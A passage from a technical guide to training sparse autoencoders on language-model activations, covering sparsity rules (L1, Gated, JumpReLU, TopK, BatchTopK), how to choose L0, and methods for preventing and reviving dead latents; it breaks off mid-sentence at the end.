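Low precision caused a different failure in JumpReLU SAEs. With the same penalty, the full-precision version ended with about 17 active latents per token, compared with 70 for the version using 8-bit averages and 86 for the one using stochastic rounding. The problem was not visible in the training loss. Rounding had erased most of the updates to the latents' learned thresholds. Keeping 32-bit averages for only the thresholds largely restored normal behaviour, although that test used a single seed and a shorter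 run.

For 262,144 latents, using 16-bit weights with 8-bit averages reduced memory from 49.57 GiB to 22.46 GiB and made each step 1.41 times as fast. Recomputing large intermediate arrays instead of storing them halved memory again but made each step take 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. With both methods, Goodfire trained an SAE with 1,048,576 latents on a single H100, but only for 200 steps, and measured quality only up to 524,288 latents.

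The savings did not appear at first: all eleven combinations ran out of memory at the same width. The code kept a few small quantities, such as biases, in 32 bits, and whenever an operation combined one of them with the largest array, the software converted the whole array to 32 bits. Measuring peak memory directly catches this kind of mistake. A first run at 73,728 latents doesn't need 8-bit averages, because full precision fits comfortably in memory.

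## Choosing how many latents may fire

Every sparse dictionary needs a rule that decides which latents fire on each token, and this rule largely determines L0, the average number that fire per token. Researchers set L0 directly with TopK and BatchTopK, but with an L1 penalty or JumpReLU they set a coefficient, train the dictionary and measure the resulting L0.

### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

The main defect of the L1 penalty is *shrinkage*: the latents fire at values that are systematically too low. Take a single latent whose decoder direction has length 1, and an activation with a component $x$ along that direction. If the latent fires at value $f$, the loss is

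$$(x - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

The derivative, $-2(x-f) + \lambda$, is zero at $f = x - \lambda/2$. With $x = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.6$, the loss is lowest at $f = 1.7$, where it is 0.09 + 1.02 = 1.11, compared with 1.20 at the accurate value of 2. Lowering $f$ from 2 to 1.7 does not make the dictionary sparser, because the latent fires either way.

In a ReLU SAE, the encoder bias can do this subtraction. The earlier six-latent example had a bias of −0.2 and a $\lambda$ of 0.5. Its loss would have been slightly lower still with a bias of −0.25, which subtracts half of $\lambda$.

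The penalty subtracts the same amount from every value, so small values lose the largest share. If it subtracts 0.3, a value of 2 loses 15% and a value of 0.5 loses 60%. Multiplying each latent by a constant after training cannot correct both. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues add that the penalty may also have led training to worse encoder and decoder directions, which rescaling does not change.

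Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage by freezing a trained decoder and the choice of active latents, then optimising only the active values. The values rose on average in ReLU SAEs, as expected if training had shrunk them, but did not consistently rise or fall in TopK SAEs. Optimising the values closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between ReLU and TopK SAEs, so shrinkage is not the only reason ReLU SAEs reconstruct less accurately.

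Penalizing the number of active latents instead of the sum of their values avoids shrinkage. Each active latent then adds $\lambda$ to the loss whatever its value, so its best value is $x$ itself, and firing lowers the loss only if $x^2 > \lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.6$, the cutoff for $x$ is about 0.77.

| Component $x$ | Best value with an L1 penalty | Best value with an L0 penalty |
|---|---|---|
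| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The number of latents that fire changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot reduce it. Gated SAEs, JumpReLU and TopK each handle this problem differently.

### Gated SAEs

The encoder of a ReLU SAE has two jobs. It decides whether a latent fires, which needs a sparsity penalty, and it estimates how strongly, which the penalty distorts. A Gated SAE gives each job its own path:

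$$z = \mathbf{1}\big[\,\pi_{\text{gate}}(x) > 0\,\big] \odot \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{gate}}(x) = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}}$, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The gate switches each latent on or off, and the magnitude path supplies its value. The loss has three parts:

$$\|x - \hat{x}(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\text{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}}(x))\|_1 + \|x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\text{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}}(x)))\|_2^2$$

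The L1 penalty applies only to the gate. No gradient passes back through the on-off switch, so with the first two terms alone, training would only push the gate shut. The third term therefore penalizes the error in reconstructing the activation from the gate's positive values. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the gate's shrunken values do not affect the real decoder.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues make the rows of $W_{\text{mag}}$ rescaled copies of the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$, which leaves only two extra parameters per latent. They trained Gated SAEs on Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B and a one-layer model. They measured shrinkage as the ratio of the size of the reconstructions to the size an unbiased SAE would produce. This ratio was close to 1 for Gated SAEs. For ReLU SAEs it was below 1 and fell further as $\lambda$ increased. In typical settings, Gated SAEs needed about half as many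 active latents as ReLU SAEs for a similar reconstruction.

Training a Gated SAE requires a second pass through the decoder, which adds 50% to the compute for each update. Total training time usually grows by much less, because producing or loading the activations takes up much of it. Gated SAEs outperformed ReLU SAEs even when the ReLU SAEs had 50% wider dictionaries to make up for the difference in compute. The researcher still has to search for the $\lambda$ that gives the desired L0.

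### JumpReLU

JumpReLU uses a single encoder and sets a latent to zero unless its pre-activation (its value before the activation function) exceeds that latent's learned threshold, $\theta_i$. A ReLU SAE can suppress false firings only by lowering the encoder bias, which also lowers the value of every genuine firing. A separate threshold lets the SAE suppress false firings without lowering the genuine ones. A Gated SAE with shared directions computes the same function but is trained with a different loss.

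Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train the thresholds with a direct penalty on L0. On any single token, a tiny change in a threshold almost never changes the loss, so the gradient is zero. Averaged over all tokens, however, the loss does change smoothly, because raising the threshold silences the latent on a small share of them. The derivative of the average loss is

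$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_i \mid \pi_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i = 2\,\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

where $\pi_i$ is the latent's pre-activation, $d_i$ is its decoder direction, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how often pre-activations fall right at the threshold. The average of $I_i$ is the rise in squared error for each firing that a higher threshold removes, and $\lambda$ is the penalty saved. The threshold stops moving when the two are equal. For the single latent above, removing a firing at the threshold adds $\theta^2$ to the error, so the threshold settles at $\sqrt{\lambda}$.

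Training estimates this derivative with a *straight-through estimator*, which substitutes an invented gradient for one that is zero or undefined. The estimate is an average over the batch, in which each token whose pre-activation lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of the threshold contributes $(I_i - \lambda)/\varepsilon$ and every other token contributes zero. The width of this window, $\varepsilon$, is called the bandwidth. Too wide a window includes tokens that are not at the threshold, while too narrow a window makes the estimate noisy because few tokens fall inside it. For example, in a batch of 4,096 tokens, a latent that fires once per 1,000 tokens fires about four times, and often none of those pre-activations lies near the threshold.

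A bandwidth is meaningful only relative to the scale of the activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that 0.001 worked across models and layers when the mean squared norm was 1. Anthropic's recipe uses 2, but it scales activations to an average norm of 48 for a model with 2,304 dimensions. On that scale 0.001 becomes about 0.05, so Anthropic's bandwidth is still about 40 times as large. A bandwidth copied from one recipe into code that uses the other's scaling would be off by a factor of about 50.

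JumpReLU needs no sorting and no second decoder pass, so each update is cheaper than with TopK or a Gated SAE. In return, the researcher has to choose a bandwidth and a starting threshold, and L0 still depends indirectly on $\lambda$. An alternative penalty aims for a chosen value:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{\|z\|_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2$$

With a target of 50, a token with 60 active latents and a token with 40 both incur a penalty of 0.04$\lambda$.

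### The tanh penalty and its schedule

Conerly and colleagues use JumpReLU with a different sparsity penalty:

$$\lambda_S \sum_i \tanh\big(c\,|z_i|\,\|d_i\|_2\big), \qquad c = 4$$

The tanh function rises steeply from zero and levels off at 1. If the decoder direction has length 1, a latent at 0.1 adds 0.38 to the sum, one at 0.5 adds 0.96, and one at 2 adds almost exactly 1. For all but weak firings, the penalty therefore nearly counts the active latents and causes almost no shrinkage. Unlike a count, it has a slope at small values, so ordinary gradients can reduce weak firings. With the factor $\|d_i\|_2$, the decoder directions don't have to be fixed at length 1. The team also lets the straight-through gradient reach all the parameters, whereas in the original JumpReLU method the sparsity penalty trains only the thresholds.

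The post recommends a coefficient $\lambda_S$ "around 10" in one passage and calls 20 a reasonable default in another. The coefficient rises linearly from zero over the entire run, so a run that ends at 20 has an average coefficient of 10, but the team does not give this as the reason for the two values. With activations scaled to an average norm of 48, the squared norm is about 2,300. At a coefficient of 20, one more strongly active latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than about 0.9% of that amount. At 10, the threshold is about 0.4%. It is best to include both values in a sweep.

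The starting threshold is also easy to get wrong. The team stores each threshold as its logarithm, $t$, and starts $t$ at 0.1. Taken literally, this gives a threshold of $e^{0.1} \approx 1.1$, not 0.1.

Raising the coefficient over the whole run gives the dictionary time to adapt, and a penalty that rises too fast can kill latents. But L0 then keeps changing until the end, so its value halfway through is a poor predictor of its final value, and stopping early gives a denser dictionary than planned. In the last 20% of Anthropic's schedule, the learning rate also falls to zero while the coefficient climbs from 16 to 20, so the dictionary can adjust less and less. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a shorter warmup in a later study of L0. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on a billion tokens, raised the coefficient over the first 100 million, and then held it constant.

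### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK has no sparsity penalty, so there is no coefficient to tune and nothing pushes activations toward low values. Two dictionaries trained with the same $k$ are also easy to compare. Selecting the top $k$ latents requires a partial sort, but in the JumpReLU study a fast approximate sort gave similar results to an exact one.

Gao and colleagues' method gives every token the same number of latents. They list this as a limitation, since a simple token may need few latents and a complicated one many.

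*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxes TopK's limit of $k$ active latents per token by keeping the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ tokens. Suppose $k = 2$ and the batch has two tokens, the first with values 5, 4, 3 and 1 and the second with 2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 2 and 0.5 for the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first token has three active latents and the second has one.

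*Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference between TopK and BatchTopK in terms of penalties. A limit on the number of active latents is equivalent to a penalty just strong enough to enforce it, so TopK implies a separate penalty strength for every token, while BatchTopK implies a single strength for the whole batch.

During training, whether a latent fires on a token depends on the other tokens in the batch. In use, the same text should always give the same latents, so after training the researcher replaces the selection with a fixed threshold, the average over many batches of the smallest value that survived. In the example, that value is 2. The dictionary then works like a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all latents. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same procedure. After the switch, L0 is no longer exactly $k$ and can drift on text unlike the training data, so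 the researcher needs to measure it again.

BatchTopK also depends on the filtering described earlier, because the tokens in a batch share a fixed total number of active latents. A first token with 50 times the usual norm can have many very large pre-activations, which leaves fewer active latents for ordinary tokens.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | The researcher chooses | Active latents per token | Shrinkage | Main cost |
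|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | $\lambda$ | varies | yes | distorted values |
| Gated | $\lambda$ | varies | no | 50% more compute per update |
| JumpReLU with L0 penalty | $\lambda$, bandwidth, starting threshold | varies | no | approximate gradient |
| TopK | $k$ | exactly $k$ | no | same budget for every token |
| BatchTopK | $k$ | varies, with mean $k$ | no | separate threshold after training |

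The studies agree that all the alternatives reconstruct better than a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty at the same L0, but they agree less about how the alternatives rank. Gao and colleagues found that TopK and Gated SAEs had about the same reconstruction error. In the JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 131,000 latents on three layers of Gemma 2 9B. JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK and consistently beat Gated SAEs. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* reports that BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK or JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B, but preserved the language model's predictions better than JumpReLU only at $k = 16$.

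These differences are small and hardly show when people look at the latents. In the JumpReLU study, five raters judged 405 latents from Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and their ratings showed no clear difference between the three. Convenience is a fair reason to choose among them. BatchTopK is the simplest for a first sweep because it fixes the average L0 while letting the number of active latents vary by token.

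### Whether L0 is a free choice

In comparisons like these, researchers plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the method with the lower curve. The plots don't show which L0 to choose, and they have mostly treated that choice as a matter of taste. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that training an SAE with the wrong L0 makes it learn the wrong latents.

Suppose, for example, that a model has two perpendicular features, A and B, each with strength 1 when active. Both are active on 20% of tokens, A alone on 30%, B alone on 10%, and neither on the remaining 40%. The true dictionary has one latent for A and one for B, while a mixed dictionary has one for A and one for the direction (A + B)/√2. Each latent that fires takes the non-negative value that gives the lowest squared error.

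| Token | Share | True, one may fire | Mixed, one may fire | True, two may fire | Mixed, two may fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 10% | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average error | | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

When only one latent may fire, the true dictionary has to leave out A or B whenever both are active. The mixed dictionary reconstructs those tokens perfectly and makes an error only when B is active alone, where its best reconstruction is half of A plus half of B. The mixed dictionary's average error is a quarter of the true dictionary's, so minimizing the error favors the mixed dictionary. When two latents may fire, the true dictionary's average error falls to zero, while the mixed dictionary's stays at 0.05.

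A limit of one latent per token fails on tokens where both features are active, even though the average number of active features is only 0.3 + 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8. BatchTopK with an average of 0.8 could use two latents on those tokens and none on the empty ones, so the true dictionary would reach zero reconstruction error. Mixing returns, however, if the average is set too low.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested that case with BatchTopK SAEs on synthetic data. Their smallest model has five perpendicular features, with an average of two active at a time, and feature 0 tends to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from the solution, and the latents for features 1 to 4 each took on part of feature 0. In a version where feature 0 tended to be absent when the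 others were present, those latents took on a negative component of it. By the same process, a latent for French poetry in a language model SAE could include a small negative component of a "Harry Potter" feature.

Their larger model has 50 features, of which 11 are active on average. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, and the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73. The correct dictionary, restricted to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. The correct dictionary would therefore look worse on a plot of error against L0. An earlier forum post, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, found the same pattern with 20 features and about five active. At an L0 of 4, the mixed dictionary had an error of 0.42 and the correct one had an error of 0.53.

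The paper also proves that if some inputs have more active features than the limit allows, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, because tilting one latent slightly towards a feature that the limit leaves out always reduces the error. The proof covers SAEs without biases, where this tilt is positive whether or not the features are correlated. The trained SAEs, however, showed no mixing at zero correlation and negative mixing at negative correlation. Their biases plausibly explain the difference, since a decoder bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature, which leaves only the variation that correlations predict.

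An L0 that is too high also does harm. With latents to spare, many dictionaries reconstruct the data equally well, so minimizing the loss need not produce the correct one. In the 50-feature model, many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, but in the forum post, most were completely broken at an L0 of 8 instead of 5. The post also found that too low an L0 mainly damaged latents for common features, while too high an L0 mainly damaged those for rare ones. Training on the sum of a low-L0 and a high-L0 reconstruction loss recovered all 20 features once the two were properly balanced, but this was only a toy test.

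### Evidence from language models

Language models can provide only indirect evidence, because their true L0 is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer each of Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, using 500 million tokens per run and three seeds for each L0. They scored each SAE on more than 100 *sparse probing* tasks, in which a simple classifier learns to detect a labelled concept from a handful of latents. The scores peaked at an L0 of around 200 in both models. Most open SAEs on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionaries, have an L0 below 100.

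They also developed a measure that needs no labels. If many latents contain a part of the same feature, their decoder directions will be similar. The measure, $c_{\text{dec}}$, is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

In the two-latent example above, the average absolute cosine between latents is 0 for the true dictionary and 0.71 for the mixed one. In a real dictionary it is never zero, because even random directions in 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017. If two latents each have a component of 0.3 along the same feature, that adds 0.09 to their cosine, well above the average for random directions.

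In the 50-feature model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In the language models, it rose sharply at low L0. The bend where this rise began was near an L0 of 200, close to where probing scores peaked. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the minimum was at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU.

The measure is better at ruling out a bad L0 than at finding the best one. For Gemma-2-2b at layer 5, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range above the bend, and its lowest point fell within that range. The measure also matched the probing scores less well at high L0. The authors recommend using it alongside other tests, and consider it most useful where no labelled concepts exist, as in models of biology or chemistry. They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimise $c_{\text{dec}}$, which worked well on toy data but took a lot of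 tuning on language models.

A single L0 may not suit every latent. Judging by the projections of activations onto the decoder directions, some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. BatchTopK applies one threshold to all latents, whereas JumpReLU learns one for each, which may be why JumpReLU's probing scores fell less at high L0.

Earlier work partly supports using a higher L0. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that latents matched known concepts better as $k$ increased, up to a point, but worse at $k = 512$, which is close to the model's 768 dimensions. However, simple token patterns explained the latents better when fewer were active. A lower L0 also gives a person fewer latents to read on each token. These are reasons to choose a lower L0 than probing results support, but doing so risks mixed latents that look simpler than they are.

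The toy models show that too low an L0 can produce wrong latents with a better training loss. The figure of 200 is much less certain, because it comes from a few layers of two small models and depends on one kind of test. It still casts doubt on the earlier rankings of activation functions. In the JumpReLU study, for example, the human raters saw latents from SAEs with an L0 of about 20, 75 and 150. If the right L0 for those SAEs is also around 200 or higher, better reconstruction at those L0s could partly come from more effective mixing.

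### A tuning procedure

The Gemma-2-2b run budgeted earlier, with 73,728 latents, can serve as an example.

1. Train pilots with 16,384 latents at several values of L0, for example 50, 100, 200 and 400. With BatchTopK these are values of $k$. With Anthropic's version of JumpReLU, try coefficients of 5, 10, 20 and 40 and measure the L0 that each produces.
2. Within each run, start dense and become sparser. Raise a penalty gradually from zero, or start $k$ above its target and lower it.
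3. On held-out text, measure L0 and plot a histogram of how often each latent fires.
4. Compute $c_{\text{dec}}$, and run a probing test if labelled data exist. Discard values of L0 below the bend.
5. Train at full width with the best remaining value and one higher value, then fix the choice for all later runs.

Each pilot has about 75 million parameters and takes about 0.45 billion operations per token to train, compared with 2 billion to run the first half of the language model. One pass through the language model can therefore supply activations to all four pilots.

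In the second step, lowering L0 is safer than raising it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on the 50-feature model, moving L0 linearly to the correct value of 11. The SAE learned the correct features when L0 started at 20, but when L0 started at 2, many latents were still wrong at the end, apparently because training had settled in a local minimum. A penalty that rises from zero gradually lowers L0.

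L0 should be read alongside the histogram of firing frequencies, because very different dictionaries can have the same L0. In a pilot with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 100, the average latent fires on 0.6% of tokens. But 50 latents that each fire on 80% of tokens would account for 40 of the 100, leaving 60 for all the others. In the JumpReLU study, fewer than 0.06% of latents fired on more than 10% of tokens. That is fewer than 80 latents out of 131,000, but 80 such latents would still account for at least 8 of the L0. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs both produced more of these high-frequency latents than Gated SAEs did, and such latents tended to be harder to interpret. A growing number of latents that never fire suggests that the penalty is too strong or rises too fast.

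The last step includes a higher L0 because the best L0 depends on width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 features, the best L0 fell from 11 to 7.6, which is the average number of the 25 most common features that are active at once. A pilot at a quarter of the final width can therefore give too low a value. If 200 works best in the pilots, sensible values to try at full width are 200 and 300.

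Plotting L0 against the coefficient is also worthwhile with JumpReLU. On the toy data, Anthropic's method kept L0 near the true value over a wide range of coefficients, so a flat stretch in the plot may be a clue to the right L0. Nobody has shown that this works in language models.

The value to fix and report is the measured L0 rather than the coefficient, because the same coefficient can give a very different L0 after a change elsewhere in the code, as in Goodfire's low-precision runs. For a cross-layer transcoder, L0 should also be reported for each layer, because the total doesn't show whether one layer accounts for most of the active latents.

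## Preventing and reviving dead latents

A dead latent takes up memory and compute but adds nothing to any reconstruction. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead in runs without countermeasures. Most remedies from 2023 and 2024 were designed to fix a fault in training. More recent work traces much of the problem to the activations, and a better initial bias can prevent those cases.

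### How long a latent has to be silent

Researchers call a latent dead if it has not fired over a given number of tokens, but that number varies widely. In the Kempner Institute's software guide *Handling Dead Codes in SAEs*, a latent is dead if it does not fire in the current batch. Mendoza-Smith used 5,000 held-out tokens in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Simon, Adams and Zou used 100,000 tokens in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), and Gao and colleagues used 10 million.

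If a latent fires on each token independently with probability $p$, its chance of staying silent over $N$ tokens is $(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$. The table gives the chance that a working latent counts as dead.

| Window in tokens | Fires once in 10,000 | Once in 100,000 | Once in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 (one batch) | 66% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 5,000 | 61% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 100,000 | about 0 | 37% | 90% |
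| 2 million | about 0 | about 0 | 14% |
| 10 million | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

Rare concepts cluster in particular documents, so real counts vary more than this.

Simon and colleagues found that the number of latents counted as dead stopped falling once the window reached around 100,000 tokens. Their dictionaries had 8,192 latents with 64 active, so the average latent fired on 0.8% of tokens. In a dictionary with 16 million latents and an L0 of 100, the average latent fires once in 160,000 tokens, so more often than not it would be wrongly counted as dead over a window of 100,000. The window should therefore grow with the width, and a dead-latent rate means little unless the window is reported with it.

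### Why a silent latent stays silent

On a single token, the reconstruction error gives latent $i$ these gradients:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = -2\,z_i\,(x-\hat{x}), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = -2\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial \pi_i}\,\big[d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})\big]\,(x-b_{\text{dec}})$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction, $w_i$ the encoder direction and $\pi_i$ the pre-activation. When the latent is silent, its value $z_i$ is zero and stays zero under a small change in $\pi_i$, so the gradients for both $d_i$ and $w_i$ are zero. If this happens on every token, the latent's weights cannot improve, however large the error is. The latent can fire again only if a shared parameter changes, competing latents weaken, or the researcher adds another source of gradient.

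Some latents are dead before training starts because their random encoder directions never produce a pre-activation high enough to activate them. Others start alive and die during training. Simon and colleagues found that a ReLU SAE on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 had no dead latents at the start, but about 80% died during training with an L1 coefficient of 0.1. Too high a learning rate can also kill latents, because one large update can push a latent's pre-activation below zero on every input.

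Adam makes such updates more likely. When a latent doesn't fire for a long time, both of Adam's running averages for its weights decay towards zero. With β values of 0.9 and 0.999, the next gradient $g$ sets them to about $0.1g$ and $0.001g^2$, so the first step is $0.1/\sqrt{0.001} \approx 3.2$ times the learning rate. The average of the gradient then keeps moving the weights, by about 32 times the learning rate in total, even if the latent never fires again. Wang and colleagues, cited by Simon's team, substantially reduced this kind of death with SparseAdam, which updates the averages only when the gradient is nonzero.

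The L1 penalty can also leave latents almost dead. In the wide one-layer dictionaries of 2023, most latents fired extremely rarely and on nothing recognisable. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work, noticed that their encoder directions were nearly identical while their decoder directions looked random. In February 2024, Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan of Anthropic proposed that these latents had never learned a useful decoder direction, so the gradient pushed their activations down whenever they fired. In their account, this gradually removed nearly all the encoder weights except those on a few neurons with small, steady values, where negative weights act as an extra negative bias.

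### Resampling

To revive dead latents, Bricken and colleagues (2023) paused training at intervals and gave each one new weights pointing towards activations that the dictionary reconstructed badly. The latent then fires on those activations and lowers their error, which gives it a gradient to learn from.

In *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, Conmy ranked resampling second only to width and tested whether the direction given to a resampled latent matters. In quick experiments on several SAEs with about 131,000 latents, he compared a version of Anthropic's method with ordinary reinitialisation, which ignores the SAE's errors. Ordinary reinitialisation gave slightly lower L0 but much lower loss recovered. In nearly all runs with the Anthropic-style method, loss recovered rose sharply at each resampling, at 20,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 steps. L0 jumped each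 time and then settled slightly above its previous value. The learning-rate warmup after each resampling also helped, but less than choosing good directions.

Gao and colleagues resampled dead latents four times per run in their ReLU and Gated baselines on GPT-2, after trying intervals of 12,500 and 25,000 steps. Those baselines ended with about as few dead latents as their TopK dictionaries, or fewer, so resampling can work well. However, it changes the dictionary suddenly, and the dictionary then needs time to settle. Latents resampled late in training, when the learning rate is already falling, have little chance to learn.

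### Ghost gradients

Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton, of the same Anthropic team as Conerly and colleagues, introduced *ghost gradients* in January 2024 as a continuous alternative. The method adds a term to the loss at every step:

1. Compute the reconstruction error vector as usual.
2. Run the dictionary again with only the dead latents, meaning those silent for 2 million tokens, and replace the ReLU with an exponential function.
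3. Scale their combined output to half the length of the error vector.
4. Compute the squared difference between that output and the error vector.
5. Scale the result to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss and add it to the total.

Training treats both scale factors as constants. The exponential has a positive slope everywhere, so even a latent with a negative pre-activation receives a gradient. Because the latent's output starts out smaller than the error it is trained to match, this gradient tends to push the pre-activation up.

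With ghost gradients, Jermyn and Templeton reported very few dead latents, often none, and results at least as good as with resampling for the same number of live latents. The method roughly doubled the compute. They argued that this was often worthwhile because more than half of a very large dictionary could die even with resampling. If exactly half the latents die, a dictionary half as wide trained with ghost gradients uses the same compute and has as many live latents.

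A month later, Conerly reported that a bug in the team's code had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, so the extra loss had applied to the whole dictionary. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse, which suggests that part of the benefit came from applying the extra loss to all latents early in training, rather than from reviving dead ones. The team also reported that ghost gradients had been a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones, and that they did not understand why.

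In March 2024, Conerly and colleagues withdrew their recommendation to use ghost gradients, which no longer gave a meaningful improvement after other changes and bug fixes. Their April recipe used neither ghost gradients nor resampling, because fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, measured over a window of 10 million samples. The encoder started as the decoder's transpose, the decoder directions could have any length, and the L1 coefficient rose from zero over the first 5% of training. The team had not tested each change separately, so it is unclear which of them made the revival methods unnecessary.

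### The AuxK loss

Gao and colleagues simplified the idea. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the reconstruction error. The AuxK loss takes the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead latents with the largest pre-activations, uses them to build a reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of that error, and adds a small multiple of the result to the main loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|e-\hat{e}\|_2^2$$

In "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders", $\alpha$ is typically 1/32 and $k_{\text{aux}}$ is a power of two near half the activation's dimension, which is 512 for GPT-2 small. Training was not very sensitive to either. The auxiliary loss reuses the pre-activations from the main pass, so it adds only about 10% to the compute. At large scale the loss was very rarely NaN, and the code set it to zero in those cases to keep the run from collapsing.

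In tests on GPT-2 small with 2 million latents and $k = 32$, AuxK and initializing the encoder to the decoder's transpose accounted for most of the reduction in dead latents. With either or both, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally fell. In the largest dictionary, 7% of the 16 million latents (about 1.1 million) were dead at the end of training.

### Pushing up the pre-activation

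AuxK and ghost gradients push dead latents towards the current error. A cruder method pushes the pre-activation of any silent latent upwards, whatever the error. In January 2025, Conerly and colleagues added such a term, the *pre-act loss*, to their JumpReLU recipe:

$$\mathcal{L}_P = \lambda_P \sum_i \text{ReLU}(\theta_i - \pi_i)\,\|d_i\|_2, \qquad \lambda_P = 3\times10^{-6}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the latent's threshold. The loss pushes a silent latent towards this threshold with constant strength and does not push an active one. The coefficient is tiny because the push applies on nearly every token. A latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens is pushed on 9,999 of them and can learn from the error only on the one where it fires. The team called the loss extremely helpful against dead latents but gave no figures.

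Their published formula uses the latent's value after the threshold in place of $\pi_i$. Taken literally, the formula would give a silent latent's encoder no gradient, because the latent's value is zero, and the loss would only lower the threshold. The name of the loss suggests that they meant the pre-activation.

In its guide, the Kempner Institute recommends a similar term, which subtracts the average pre-activation of dead latents from the loss, with a coefficient between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. The institute warns that the dead count can fall merely because latents have started to fire as "dense" noise. The one-batch window increases that risk. With batches of 4,096 tokens, a healthy latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens counts as dead in 96% of batches, so the term keeps pushing it to fire more often. The institute suggests reducing the coefficient to zero once the dead count has stabilised.

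### A starting bias that makes every latent fire

Conerly and colleagues (2025) also try to prevent dead latents before training starts. They run a sample of data through the encoder and set each latent's bias so that the latent fires on a fraction $10{,}000/m$ of the sample, where $m$ is the number of latents. About 10,000 latents then fire on each token, whatever the value of $m$. With 73,728 latents, each fires on 13.6% of tokens.

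The bias for each latent is $\theta_i - q$, where $\theta_i$ is the latent's threshold and $q$ is the value that 13.6% of its pre-activations exceed when computed without the bias. For example, if the threshold is 1.1 and $q$ is 3.0, the bias is −1.9. With 10,000 or fewer latents, the formula for the target firing rate would make every latent fire on every token, so a small pilot run needs a lower target.

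This initialisation suits a sparsity coefficient that rises slowly from zero. Every latent gets gradients from the first batch, and the penalty then reduces L0 from 10,000 to its final value. The team thinks the initialisation is important for avoiding dead latents but published no comparison with training without it.

### How the average activation kills latents

The same settings leave almost no latents dead on GPT-2 but 72% dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, and the methods above don't show why. Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on language, vision, protein and genomic models and found that much of the difference existed before the first training step. Within the protein model ESM3, the share of dead latents ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the layer.

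In the layers with many dead latents, a few dimensions have a large, nearly constant value on every token. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with an encoder weight of 0.01 on that dimension gets +10 from it on every token and always fires, while one with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never fires. Filtering out extreme tokens, as described earlier, doesn't help because every token has the large value.

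Let $\mu$ be the vector of average activations, one for each dimension, and $\sigma$ the vector of their standard deviations (not the activation function that $\sigma$ stood for earlier). Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by

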